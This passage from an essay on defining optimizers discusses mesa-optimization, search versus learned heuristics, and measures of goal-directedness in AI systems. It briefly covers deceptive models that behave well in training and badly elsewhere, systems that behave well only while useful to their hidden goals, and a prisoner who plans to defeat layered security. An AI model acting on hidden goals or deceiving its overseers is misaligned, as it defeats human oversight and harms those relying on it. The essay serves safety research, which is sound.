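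The cost function f matters too. Under f(x) = x², a small amount of search takes very few bits. But suppose any search at all requires a fixed 50 bits in addition to the x². The best choice is then no search for N up to 14 and only search from N = 15. Gradient descent may not make that jump even where search would be better, because it proceeds by small improvements and, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, an optimization algorithm may use up effort without helping until much of it is in place. They call this the problem of *reachability*.

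They also assume that f does not depend on N, reasoning that a search algorithm looks much the same in any environment. They note that limited computing power caps x. If a network's fixed number of layers allows only 2 bits of search, then at N = 10 tuned rules supply 9.6 of the 11.6 bits in each situation. In this model, search becomes attractive when situations share little, when training can build a search in useful stages, and when the finished system has time to run it.

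### Short programs and fast programs

Their other argument is that training tends to favor simple solutions, and a search can be a very short description of a complicated policy. Training may favor simplicity because developers penalize large weights, parts of a network share weights, or networks of a given design fit simple functions more readily. Suppose the way through a maze passes 10,000 junctions, with two ways onward at each. Writing out the turns takes 10,000 bits. A program that searches for a path has the same length whatever the maze, so training on a single maze could produce a general maze solver if the preference for short programs were strong enough. This depends on structure in the task, and Hubinger and colleagues don't expect search to give a shorter description of a classifier trained on random noise.

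A preference for speed, by contrast, favors heuristics over search. On AXRP, Hubinger compared an optimizer with a lookup table that behaves identically. The table is fast but enormous because it stores every answer, while the optimizer is compact but slow because it has to generate and compare options. If training penalizes running time, the base optimizer does better to find the useful heuristics during training, so that the finished system has little to compute. Hubinger agreed with Filan that selecting for networks with few layers would discourage search. Memory encourages it, since a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, can continue a calculation over many steps.

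This reasoning led Hubinger and colleagues to conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. A Boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates without loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. The intuition behind the conjecture is that a designer could wire in the results the search would have produced and remove the gates that do the searching.

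The intuition is stronger for depth than for size. If a problem's input is 40 yes-or-no facts, a circuit can pick the right entry from a complete table in about 40 stages of two-way selection. That circuit is shallow, but the table may need around a trillion entries. A search could be far smaller because it uses the same gates for every input. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, an essay on the same question, accordingly treats the preferences for small circuits and for shallow ones as separate.

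A later argument by Hubinger counts against his group's conjecture about size. Suppose the task is to classify an image using a set of labelled examples supplied with it. Storing an answer for every possible set of examples would take an immense circuit, so the smallest circuit that can do the task may well contain a learning algorithm, which is a kind of search. Hubinger used a premise of this sort to argue that a minimal circuit could be deceptive, meaning it could behave well in training and badly elsewhere. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* expresses doubt about his proof. The premise is plausible for sufficiently large families of tasks, but nobody has established it for the smallest circuit that handles a realistic family.

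*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a 2022 essay, argues as its main objection to the simplicity argument that real training does not select purely for short programs or purely for fast ones. A program's description length does not reflect its running time. One of the shortest sorting programs shuffles a list at random until it is in order, which for ten different items takes 3,628,800 shuffles on average. Gradient descent works within a fixed budget of computation and memory, which the essay illustrates with 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. A search inside the network uses part of that budget, which could have gone to better heuristics.

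The essay allows for exceptions, such as randomly generated mazes, which have few regularities for heuristics to exploit. Search there takes little more computation than the alternatives, so a preference for simplicity could favor search. Evolution may be another exception, because a genome has to specify a brain using far less information than the brain contains. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point, and add that gradient descent has no such bottleneck because it sets each weight directly. Humans are therefore weaker evidence of what gradient descent will produce.

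One reply in the discussion below the essay is that simple behaviours take up more of the space of possible weights, so gradient descent is more likely to find them wherever it starts. The essay's defence is that gradient descent favours functions that are small by a mathematical measure called a norm, and that these need not have short descriptions. The disagreement depends on how much of a network a search would take up, and Hubinger told AXRP that he did not know. He thought a plain network with enough layers could carry out a basic search, but guessed that most networks of the time did not. The simplicity argument is therefore strongest for a hypothetical process that picks the shortest program and ignores running time. For a network with a fixed number of layers, it shows that search has an advantage, but not that the advantage outweighs the share of the network a search would take up.

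### Hard cases for the definition

The tic-tac-toe program that looks up six cached values and plays the highest is a hard case. The definition, read literally, covers this program because it scores six candidates on an explicit function and selects the best. Hubinger and colleagues do not seem to read it that way. They write that an ordinary deep Q-learning agent, which picks actions by cached value, would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well, and that this would make it a mesa-optimizer. If taking the highest cached value were enough, the agent would already be an optimizer without the search. One way to justify their reading is that the programmer wrote the final comparison, while mesa-optimization concerns what the network has learned. That explains why the network is not a mesa-optimizer, but not why the whole program would fail to be an optimizer.

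*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* instead defines search as evaluating a number of candidates before returning the best, and treats a process as more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. The search requirement was supposed to divide systems into two kinds, but this definition makes search a matter of degree. Looking up six values is a very small search, and a chess engine that examines tens of thousands of positions does a large one.

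The discussion below that essay contrasts the essay's use of "search" with John Wentworth's. Wentworth takes search to be general problem solving, meaning a procedure that accepts any objective from a broad class and returns a plan that does well on it. The cached values don't meet this definition, because they can't be used for a new objective without more training. But his definition doesn't require comparing candidates, so it includes methods that calculate the optimum in one step, which the essay's definition excludes. People who agree that optimizers search can therefore disagree about which programs search.

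*Attention*, the operation by which transformer networks such as language models combine information from different parts of their input, also resembles a search. At each position, the network scores every position it can draw on, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the information there. Scores of 2, 0 and 0, for example, give weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If comparing items by score and giving the most weight to the highest were enough to make a network an optimizer, every transformer would be one before any training, and the definition could not be used to tell whether training had produced an optimizer.

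The definition can exclude ordinary attention, because it requires a search through possible outputs, plans or strategies. Attention usually weighs pieces of information about the input, and a high score means that a piece is relevant, not that an action would turn out well. A network could still use attention as part of a search if earlier layers had produced several candidate actions and estimates of their results. Finding out whether trained networks do this requires experiments on their internal activity.

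Requiring an explicit objective also raises difficulties. Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* considers a guided missile that keeps a simple model of its target's position and steers by a formula. The missile represents an objective and models the world, but it has no goal in Hubinger and colleagues' sense because it compares no alternatives, so an explicit objective is not enough. *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* raises the opposite problem: most human optimization is implicit, so humans, the standard example of mesa-optimizers, appear to fail the definition.

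How much this matters depends on what "explicit" means. On AXRP, Filan asked Hubinger about a maze program with misleading variable names. Its variable "my_utility" holds the length of a path, and "my_maximizer" holds a function that minimizes, so the program finds the shortest path. Hubinger answered that its objective is the negative of the one the label suggests. An objective is therefore explicit because of how the system uses it to select, regardless of its name. Hubinger also allowed that a network's objective might be spread over many neurons that have other functions as well, and he hoped researchers could still extract it. On that broader reading humans may qualify, but someone has to discover how a system works before they can tell whether its objective is explicit.

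Hubinger and colleagues used this definition because they were worried about systems that consistently push towards a coherent but unsafe objective, and they assumed that internal search gives a system enough structure to have such an objective. In a footnote, they call the assumption reasonable but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

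Simple cases suggest that run-time search is neither necessary nor sufficient for pursuing a goal. The table of 627 moves pursues a good result from every position without searching. Another program might run a full tree search at every move but choose at random each time whether to look for a win or a loss. It would meet the definition throughout the game without consistently pursuing any result.

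Filan raised the first of these problems on AXRP. He asked whether "mesa-optimizer" was the right category to worry about, since a table that could reproduce everything a dangerous mesa-optimizer does would be just as dangerous. Hubinger thought training was very unlikely to produce such a table, because the table would have to store the results of complex optimization even for situations outside the training data. That is a claim about how learned rules generalize, and the definition of an optimizer cannot settle it.

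## The view that an optimizer is known by its results

On a rival view, a system counts as an optimizer if it reliably brings about an outcome from many starting points and despite disturbance, regardless of how it does so. The table of 627 answers and the tree search that filled it in make the same moves, so either both are optimizers or neither is.

The boat from the regulator problem shows why this view is appealing. If an engineer replaces a solver that works out the best correction at every step with the rule u = −0.618x, the boat follows exactly the same course. If a wave raises the boat's error from 1.46 to 8 while the rule is steering, the error then falls to 3.06, 1.17 and 0.45, as it would under the solver. Someone can predict where the boat will end up, or how hard it would be to keep it off course, without knowing which controller is on board. On the strict view, however, the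 boat no longer has an optimizer once the engineer has replaced the solver.

Reliability is required to exclude luck. A boat with a jammed rudder may drift back to its course once, but it won't return from every starting point or after every wave.

### Returning after a disturbance

Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, turned this idea into a definition in 2020. An *optimizing system* tends to move from anywhere in a large set of configurations, the *basin of attraction*, into a smaller set, the *target set*, even when something disturbs it on the way. The system includes both the thing that acts and the thing it acts on.

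A thermostat qualifies if the system is the thermostat, the heater and the house together. With the dial at 20 degrees, a house at 12 degrees warms to 20. If an open window lets the temperature drop to 15, the house warms up again once the window is shut. Severe cold may put the house outside the basin, because the heater may be too weak to bring it back to 20 degrees. The system also has the property Flint calls *retargetability*, because turning the dial gives it a new target.

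A bottle cap doesn't qualify. The basin and the target set would both be the arrangements in which the water is inside the bottle, so the system has no smaller set to move into. It also doesn't recover from disturbance. If someone takes out a drop of water, the drop has no tendency to go back in.

A chess policy without search qualifies as an optimizing system, at least against weak opponents. The system is the policy, the board and the opponent, and the target set contains the positions in which the opponent is checkmated. If a bystander moves one of the policy's pawns between turns, the policy picks its next move from the new position and will usually still win. A recording of the moves from one won game would fail at the opponent's first new reply. The policy differs from the recording in using feedback from the board, which a rule can do as well as a search can. Flint does not count a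 network that identifies faces as an optimizing system, although it too may need only one forward pass. Its label has no effect on the next photograph, whereas a chess move changes the board from which the policy must choose its next move.

Because the definition applies to whole systems, Flint thinks it is often a mistake to ask which part is the optimizer, like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. For example, a person earning money and the economy around them form an optimizing system. That system needs the person's liver, but it makes little sense to ask whether the liver does the optimizing.

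Flint's definition identifies a target but not a full objective, so an optimizing system in Flint's sense can be far from optimal. In the boat problem, any multiplier between 0 and 2 eventually brings x to zero, because every step shrinks the error. The rules u = −0.3x and u = −0.618x therefore have the same target and the same basin, but only the second has the lowest total cost when R = 1.

### Acting as if

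The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave an earlier version of the view, based on prediction. Someone playing against a chess computer could try to predict its moves from the physics of its circuits or from its program. They could also assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, and so expect it to make a good move. Dennett calls this third method the *intentional stance*, and anything it works for is an *intentional system*. According to Lancaster University's lecture notes *The Intentional Stance*, the test is pragmatic and does not depend on whether the computer "really" has desires.

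The method also has to be efficient. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), by the philosopher Stephen Stich, quotes Dennett as writing that the intentional stance is the most efficient way to predict some computers. A large chess network meets this condition whether or not it searches, because an observer can find a good move far more easily than trace millions of weights.

A thermostat is a doubtful case. The description "it closes the switch below 65 degrees Fahrenheit" is as short, and predicts as much, as saying that it wants the room at 65 degrees and believes that closing the switch will warm it. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, discusses what he calls a unity condition. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and its goal shows what those behaviours have in common, which a purely physiological account would not. One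 mechanism accounts for everything a thermostat does, so the goal unifies nothing further.

The economist Milton Friedman used similar reasoning in 1953 to defend the assumption that firms maximize profit. He argued that an expert billiard player makes shots as if he knew the formulas for the paths of the balls, could judge angles exactly by eye and calculate instantly. Nobody believes he does this, but the prediction works because a player who couldn't get nearly the same results would not be an expert. Similarly, firms may set prices by habit or by chance, but those whose habits happen to be profitable grow and the others tend to disappear. Selection leaves firms that behave as if they calculated, much as gradient descent can produce a network of rules that behaves as if it planned.

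Friedman wrote that a statement of where an as-if hypothesis works is an essential part of the hypothesis, a condition that people who borrow his argument tend to leave out. For example, the formula for bodies falling in a vacuum works for a compact ball dropped from a roof but fails for a feather. "The player shoots as if he knew the physics" is therefore incomplete without the range of tables and balls for which it holds.

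### Whether humans pass the internal test

In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, Matthew Barnett uses humans to argue against requiring internal search. He thinks the brain usually considers no more than three or four options before acting, so the heuristics that suggest those options do most of the selection. He also sees little reason to believe that the brain compares even those few against an explicit objective. Yet humans can be very dangerous. If they are not mesa-optimizers, a system does not have to be one to be dangerous, and a researcher who looks for an explicit objective inside a network could miss the danger. Barnett would accept a definition based on the intentional stance instead.

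In the discussion of the essay, one participant described three prisoners. The first thinks about escape all the time. The second never plans an escape but would walk through an open door. The third lives like the second for 23 hours a day and plans an escape for one hour. Suppose the prison has five layers of security, each failing one time in ten. If the failures are independent, a prisoner who relies on chance gets through all five once in 100,000 attempts, but a prisoner who plans can arrange for them to fail together. For a prison designer, the third prisoner is therefore much more like the first, even though he plans for only about 4% of the day.

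This reply weakens Barnett's argument without defeating it. People do sometimes compare plans deliberately, and much of the danger they pose may come from those occasions. But the reply shows only that humans search, which leaves Barnett's doubt about an explicit objective unanswered. Barnett himself considers the intentional stance a low-resolution model, useful until researchers understand a system's mechanism well enough to replace it.

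### Agent or device

Dennett's test depends on an observer's judgement of what is useful. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, replaced the observer with a calculation. They describe a system as a *device* if they specify its outputs directly from its inputs, and as an *agent* if they specify a goal and assume that it mostly acts well for that goal. Each kind of description gives a probability to the behaviour that the system actually showed. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

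P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Here M_g is the average probability of the behaviour under all the agent descriptions, and M_d is the average under all the device descriptions.

They tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent descriptions covered four goals, one for each balloon, and allowed for mistakes. The device descriptions were tables that gave a move for each combination of the triangle's last move and the type of cell in front of it. With 24 combinations and four possible moves, there are 4²⁴ such tables, or about 280 trillion, before allowing for mistakes. The experimenter could dictate the triangle's path, so the method could use only its behaviour.

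When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its moves were about 940 times as probable under the agent descriptions. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, its moves were more than 200 million times as probable under the device descriptions. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, was still classified as an agent. One that followed the walls was classified as a device, although a person might say that it wanted to avoid them. That result depends partly on the list of goals, which did not include avoiding walls.

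Orseau and colleagues also discuss AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which is a case close to the chess policy. Its policy network could play at a high level without tree search. They call such a system entirely reactive, yet they say it strongly invites the intentional stance, because "it wants to win" is a much shorter description than a list of its weights. They offer this as an informal example and did not run the calculation on it.

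### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) proposed a score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), instead of sorting systems into two categories. A system is goal-directed towards an objective to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimizing this objective" predicts its actions better than chance.

The hypothesis has to cover incompetent optimizers as well as perfect ones. For every level of success that a system could reach, they therefore take the policy that reaches it and is otherwise as random as possible. *Entropy* is the measure of that randomness. For a single decision, these policies have the form

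π_β(a | s) = exp(β·U(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β·U(s, b))

U(s, a) is the expected value of the objective after action a in situation s, and the sum runs over all the available actions b. The number β sets the level of competence. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the best action takes over. MEG is the score of whichever of these policies predicts the system best:

MEG = max_β E[ log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n) ]

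E is the average over the situations the system meets and the actions it takes, n is the number of available actions, and the logarithms are natural. For a series of decisions, the scores add up, and U is replaced by a kind of cached value that accounts for later decisions.

Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right, with equal probability. Let U be +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't, and suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-predicting policy also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, which requires e^β/(e^β + e^−β) = 0.8, so β = log 2 = 0.69. Its average log probability is 0.8·log 0.8 + 0.2·log 0.2 = −0.50. Choosing a direction by coin toss gives log ½ = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG.

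| Behaviour of the mouse | Best β | MEG towards the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 |
| Towards the cheese 80% of the time | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Always towards the cheese | ∞ | 0.69 |
| Always away from the cheese | −∞ | 0.69 |
| Always left | 0 | 0 |

The mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as the one that always finds it, because the objective predicts both perfectly once β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could mark cases of avoidance. The mouse that always goes left gets the cheese half the time, but the objective doesn't help predict what it does.

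They also tested the measure on a grid with a cliff and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards it. As they made a policy more random, its score fell towards zero. When they enlarged the goal region from one square to four, the score of an optimal policy fell too. More policies do well when the goal is easy, so success is weaker evidence of optimization.

MEG depends only on a system's policy and its surroundings, so the table of 627 answers and the tree search must have the same score for any objective, as the results view requires. MEG also shares a weakness of that view, since it covers only the situations that come up. According to MacDermott and colleagues, two almost identical policies can have very different scores if their first moves lead to different parts of an environment. They suggest that knowing a network's algorithm might one day give a more robust answer.

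### Measures since 2024

A low MEG can mean that a system is not pursuing the goal or that it is bad at it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these possibilities by comparing a model with its own abilities:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

Suppose a model must build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks, and it measures their heights with some error. If random choices average 15 cm, full use of its measuring skill would average 17 cm, and its towers average 16.5 cm, then GD is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it fully uses the skill it has.

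Everitt and colleagues estimated those abilities from separate subtasks and tested eight models in March and April 2025. Most models did not fully use their abilities. They often took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. The number of measurements a model took before it stopped was a flawed alternative score, because language models can get stuck repeating an output, and a high count could come from that repetition as easily as from persistence.

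Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids to a goal square. Mirroring or rotating a grid made no significant difference to its performance, as one would expect if it were pursuing the goal. They then added a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. When a useless key lay on one of two equally short routes, the model collected it 67% of the time. In the first of these key tests, the model still reached the goal in nearly 99% of runs, so someone who recorded only whether it arrived would have missed its attraction to keys.

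Arghal and colleagues conclude that behavioural tests need support from evidence about a model's internal representations. Repeated failure may come from a lack of ability, and a system with other goals may behave well for as long as doing so is useful to it. The second problem is hard for any measure based on results, because the behaviour that would reveal those goals may not have happened yet.

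Some tests mix the two kinds of evidence. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale by Chiappetta and Mahari that rates how steadily a system keeps to a purpose when someone tries to redirect it. The lowest level combines "no goal representation" with purely reactive behaviour. A chess policy without search would be hard to place at that level, because it reacts only to the current board yet keeps playing to win whatever its opponent does.

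### An objective for every behaviour

If optimizing means behaving as though one had an objective, everything may qualify, because any behaviour fits a trivial objective like the one Hubinger and colleagues gave the bottle cap.

The usual reply is to restrict the objectives in advance. In the boat problem, suppose the cost must have the form x² + R·u², with R at least zero. A multiplier of 0.3 is then optimal for R = 7.8, but a multiplier of 1.5, which overshoots at every step, is not optimal for any R. MacDermott and colleagues restrict objectives by defining them over outcomes, such as getting the cheese, rather than actions. If "going left" counted as an outcome, the mouse that always goes left would get the maximum score. For the same reason, they warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would reveal little. Orseau and colleagues mention that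 one could instead give long and complicated objectives a low prior probability.

Flint's definition has a similar problem. A metal bar that is hot at one end meets it, because the bar moves towards an even temperature from almost any starting condition and does so again if someone reheats one end. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also meets it, and Flint accepts the ball as a weak case. An observer can also enlarge the basin by including irrelevant variables that always return to zero. Applying the definition therefore requires someone to decide which variables and target sets are natural.

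In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such choice is objective. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry, and its behaviour so far may fit all three. They also imagine a mouse that will fall into a black hole whichever way it goes, so random movement looks the same as a determined effort to get there. In the MEG formula, equal outcomes give equal probabilities for every β, so the mouse scores zero. That score is reasonable as a statement about evidence, and MacDermott and colleagues say that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness does not show that it is absent. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that these measures record only how well a formal model fits a system.

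*The Veto Variable* (2026) answers that such a measure makes the interpretation explicit, because it specifies the candidate objectives it is relative to. This seems right, though limited. Two observers who agree on the cheese as the objective and on the model of the situation will both calculate 0.19 for the mouse. They cannot answer "is it an optimizer?" without specifying what it optimizes. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay about Dennett and AI safety, similarly recommends that people stop debating whether future systems will "be agents".

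### A machine that only looks things up

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block argued against judging minds by behaviour. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. Whenever someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It could pass any conversational test of that length, but Block thought that it had no more intelligence than a toaster and that all the intelligence in its replies belonged to the people who wrote them.

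One response is that nobody could build a machine that stores all its conversations. Even if a person had only 1,000 possible remarks at each turn, a conversation containing ten of the person's remarks could go 10³⁰ ways. A machine of ordinary size that talks sensibly on any subject must therefore be computing its replies in some way that needs less storage. We can infer this from its behaviour and size together, but we can't infer from them whether it computes its replies by search.

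The response doesn't help with small cases, because the table of 627 moves is a Block machine for tic-tac-toe and fits easily on any computer. A defender of the results view can agree that the table has no intelligence and still call it an optimizer, using "optimizer" to describe what happens to the game. Block's argument was about intelligence, which many people think depends on how a system produces its answers. The dispute here is over whether optimizing depends on that too, so the example cannot settle it.

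### A solver that answers in one step

Another objection is that some programs plainly optimize but never converge on anything. Flint's example of an optimizing system does converge. It is a program that finds the square root of 2 by minimizing (x² − 2)² with gradient descent. Starting at 1 with a suitable step size, it moves to 1.20, 1.33 and 1.39 on its way to 1.414. If someone overwrites the 1.39 with 2, the next value is 1.20, and the program still reaches the same answer.

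A program can minimize x² − 6x by setting the derivative, 2x − 6, to zero and solving for x, which gives 3. It makes no sequence of guesses, and it does not recover from interference. If someone changes the 6 to an 8 halfway through the calculation, it returns 4. By Flint's definition, this program running alone is not an optimizing system, although it solves an optimization problem exactly. The strict view also has trouble with it, because the program compares no candidates.

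Flint's definition can still cover a larger system that contains such a solver. For example, the regulator's correction also came from setting a derivative to zero, and a boat that recalculates the correction at every step returns to its course after each wave. But the solver itself remains unclassified, and two programs with the same output can be classified differently under a definition that was supposed to ignore implementation.

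Dennett's version of the view handles the case more easily. An observer who knows the function and assumes the program will return its minimum can predict the answer, whether the program finds it by algebra or by a thousand small steps.

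## The view that optimizing is a matter of degree

The strict view and the results view both sort systems into optimizers and non-optimizers. On a third view, most capable systems combine stored results with fresh calculation, so it is more useful to ask how much of each a system uses, and in which of its parts.

Language models provide a simple case. Developers often want answers that score highly on a *reward model*, which is a network that predicts how people would rate an answer. They can generate n answers at run time, score them all and return the best. They can also train the language model against the same scores, so that its first answer tends to be good. A reader of Conjecture's essay pointed out that the sampling is direct optimization and the training amortizes it. If each answer is good with probability p, and the reward model always recognizes a good answer, the chance of returning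 a good one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Language model | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training (p = 0.1) | 10% | 19% | 34% | 81% |
| After training (p = 0.5) | 50% | 75% | 94% | over 99.9% |

Three answers from the trained model (88%) are better than sixteen from the untrained one. On the strict view, the system becomes an optimizer when n goes from 1 to 2, because it then compares outputs by an explicit score. Nothing else about it changes abruptly at that point.

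In *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive* (2026), Raymond Douglas distinguishes behaviour shaped by selection from behaviour guided by predictions. He says the division is "not a perfect binary" and lists AlphaZero's training on its own games as a mixed case. He also warns that people who see little computation in a finished system may underestimate how much went into finding its behaviour.

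### What more computation would do

Beren Millidge, who wrote Conjecture's essay, compares direct and amortized optimizers by what they would do with more computation. A direct optimizer would search further. If each chess position has about 30 legal moves and a program examines all of them, looking two moves further ahead takes about 900 times as much work. With unlimited computation, the program would find the best move using only the rules of the game.

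An amortized optimizer with unlimited computation would instead reach the best possible description of its training data. Suppose that in one position the players in the data castled 70% of the time and captured a pawn 30% of the time, and that they all missed a winning sacrifice. A perfect model of those games would give the sacrifice a probability of zero. Millidge's example is asking a language model for a textbook from 2100 that explains how to make AI safe. The training data contain no such book, only people's guesses about what it might say, so a better model would imitate those guesses more accurately.

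Millidge therefore expects amortized systems to stay near their training data. In a new situation they depend on how well the learned function generalizes, and he doubts that neural networks generalize very far. He also expects their returns on computation to diminish along a predictable curve, which would make sudden jumps in ability unlikely. If error fell with the 0.1 power of computation, for example, halving the error would take 1,024 times as much computation. If the training data included no dangerous behaviour, more computation should make the system safer, and the main risk would be mistakes in generalization.

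One of several objections from readers of the essay was that extra computation in reinforcement learning is mostly used to gather more experience, so the data do not stay fixed. With unlimited experience, the data could include everything a direct optimizer would find, and removing the dangerous parts might be as hard as restricting the search. This is a serious problem for the argument because in expert iteration a tree search supplies the training targets, so if the search finds the sacrifice, the network learns to play it. Staying near the training data then does little to limit what the network can do.

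Another reader questioned the predictability. The known curves describe error on data like the training data, and nobody can list all the other situations a system might meet. A third objected that almost anything can be described as modelling a distribution, so the description doesn't make a system safe. Experiments are needed to find out how far trained policies stray from their data.

### Why mixtures are likely

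Millidge thinks advanced AI will probably be a mixture that relies mostly on amortization, though he says he is highly uncertain. Planning works well in board games, where the options are few and their results certain. It is much harder when there are many possible actions, chance affects the results, or part of the situation is hidden. Errors also accumulate. A model that predicts each step correctly 95% of the time predicts a sequence of twenty steps correctly only 36% of the time. In practice, planners therefore replan after every step and use learned policies and values to keep each search small.

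Amortization also saves computation. *Amortized Latent Steering* (Egbuna, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) reports that methods that refine or check a language model's answer at run time can take 10 to 100 times as much computation per query. The paper replaces one such method with a single precomputed vector that adjusts the model's internal activity using a constant amount of computation.

Millidge also cites humans as evidence that direct and amortized optimization can be mixed. People mostly act on amortized responses when a task is familiar or they are distracted, and they can plan when a task is new and they have the energy. Programs like AlphaGo use amortization in fixed places, whereas people seem to change the balance to suit the task. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"* (DragonGod, 2023) therefore recommends treating the two types as ends of a spectrum.

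### Selection and control

Abram Demski wrote *Selection vs Control* in 2019 because he thought Hubinger and colleagues' definition covered only one of two things that people call optimization. *Selection* can try an option, evaluate it, discard it and try another, and only the final choice counts. *Control* follows a single path through the world, where it cannot undo an action and each action affects which options are available later. *Control vs Selection*, a later essay, illustrates the difference with two ways of finding a target. A person who can teleport anywhere and back can use selection, but a heat-seeking missile has to steer toward the target, which is control.

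A distilled chess policy is a controller because it plays a move and can't take it back. Training did the selection earlier, by trying many settings of the policy's weights and keeping the last. A chess engine with a tree search is also a controller, since it gets only one attempt at each game, but it contains a selection process that tries moves in the tree before playing one. This search also involves control, because the engine must choose which line to examine next and can't recover the time it uses.

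Demski considers whether the time needed to evaluate an option could separate selection from control. Suppose an engine has one second per move. It can examine a million positions if evaluating each one takes a microsecond, but only a hundred if each takes ten milliseconds. If each takes two seconds, the engine has to play whatever its policy suggests. This makes the change from selection to control gradual, but Demski found exceptions. A thermostat with a perfect thermometer still doesn't search, and a tree search is still selection when its evaluations are rough.

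He preferred to test whether each outcome counts as it happens. A gambler choosing among slot machines with fixed odds can return to any machine at any time, but still exercises control because every pull costs money. The test does not work for evolution, which he regards as selection even though every organism's life is a real outcome. He ended by suggesting that selection and control may be two ways of analyzing a system, and admitted that he was still somewhat confused.

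The boat shows how the two analyses can disagree. Suppose a solver assumes that x′ = x + u, but the rudder is only half as effective, so in fact x′ = x + u/2. With R = 1, the solver finds the exact optimum in its model at every step, so it cannot be improved as a selector. On the water, its total cost is 2.65x², compared with 2.56x² for the best possible controller. The rule u = −0.618x makes the same corrections and has the same cost. Demski's distinction therefore gives little support to a single scale from rule to optimizer, and more to the idea that the answer depends on which part of a system someone examines, and for what purpose.

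### The grandmaster's one second

A chess grandmaster who has one second to move cannot work through a tree of variations, so the move comes from heuristics shaped by years of play, including many games in which there was time to calculate. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, an essay from the winter 2022 cohort of a training program for AI safety researchers, proposes that one forward pass of a neural network works in a similar way. It predicts a mix of heuristics and fragments of search, such as a few steps along one line of play with the familiar steps left out.

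Their main argument is that tree search would take up too much space in an ordinary network. Tree search repeats the same operation many times, but each layer has its own weights and runs once, so the network would have to store a copy of the operation in several layers. An n-layer network that used its layers for n steps of tree search would probably play worse than one that filled them with heuristics. Networks can also represent many features with the same neurons, which lets them do several things at once and makes a clean, step-by-step procedure less attractive.

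The same design could support parts of a search. Transformers have a *residual stream*, a running record that every layer reads and adds to. An early layer could write a possible move into it, and a later layer could evaluate the result. The essay also mentions that AlphaGo Zero's network, playing Go without tree search, had an Elo rating of 3,055, higher than those of the best human players, though it acknowledges that this doesn't show how the network chooses its moves.

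They concluded that mesa-optimization increases gradually from one model to the next and has no clear starting point. But the essay uses the term inconsistently. It says the grandmaster is not optimizing during that second, but also that networks resembling the grandmaster already do mesa-optimization. Both can be true only if mesa-optimization includes approximating the results of a search, which Hubinger and colleagues' definition excludes.

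The essay's predictions are more definite. One concerns the *knapsack problem*, in which a program has to choose the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. Suppose the limit is 4 kilograms, item A weighs 3 and is worth 5, and items B and C each weigh 2 and are worth 3. The heuristic "take the item with the most value per kilogram" picks A, after which nothing else fits, for a total of 5. The best choice is B and C, for a total of 6. *Dynamic programming* finds it by considering one item at a time and updating a list of the best totals for limits of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 kilograms:

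- after A: 0, 0, 0, 5, 5
- after B: 0, 0, 3, 5, 5
- after C: 0, 0, 3, 5, 6

The last number becomes 6 because C's value of 3 can be added to the best total for the remaining 2 kilograms, which is also 3.

| Case | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Networks trained on small knapsack problems | They use heuristics with some features of optimization, and do not rediscover the recursive or dynamic-programming solution | A network computes lists of best totals like those above |
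| Networks trained on mazes or chess | They do not apply one search procedure over and over | Successive layers repeat the same step to extend paths or lines of play |
| GPT-3 playing chess | Most moves come from heuristics learned from the training data, without an internal optimizer | A general search component chooses the moves |
| GPT-3 suggesting moves in chess and Go | It uses different internal circuits for the two games | One circuit searches for moves in both |

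A co-author wrote in the discussion that finding dynamic programming in a network would change their view "quite a bit". The other entries in the last column follow from the predictions. It is easier to test what the essay rules out than what it expects, because almost any partial look-ahead could count as a fragment of search. Both kinds of test require studying what networks compute internally.

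### Whether fixed depth rules out a search

Millidge also thought that a fixed number of layers, with no loops or branching, made it hard for a network to contain a powerful search. A reader replied that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer needs, and that people assume it needs repetition because the familiar examples are tree searches.

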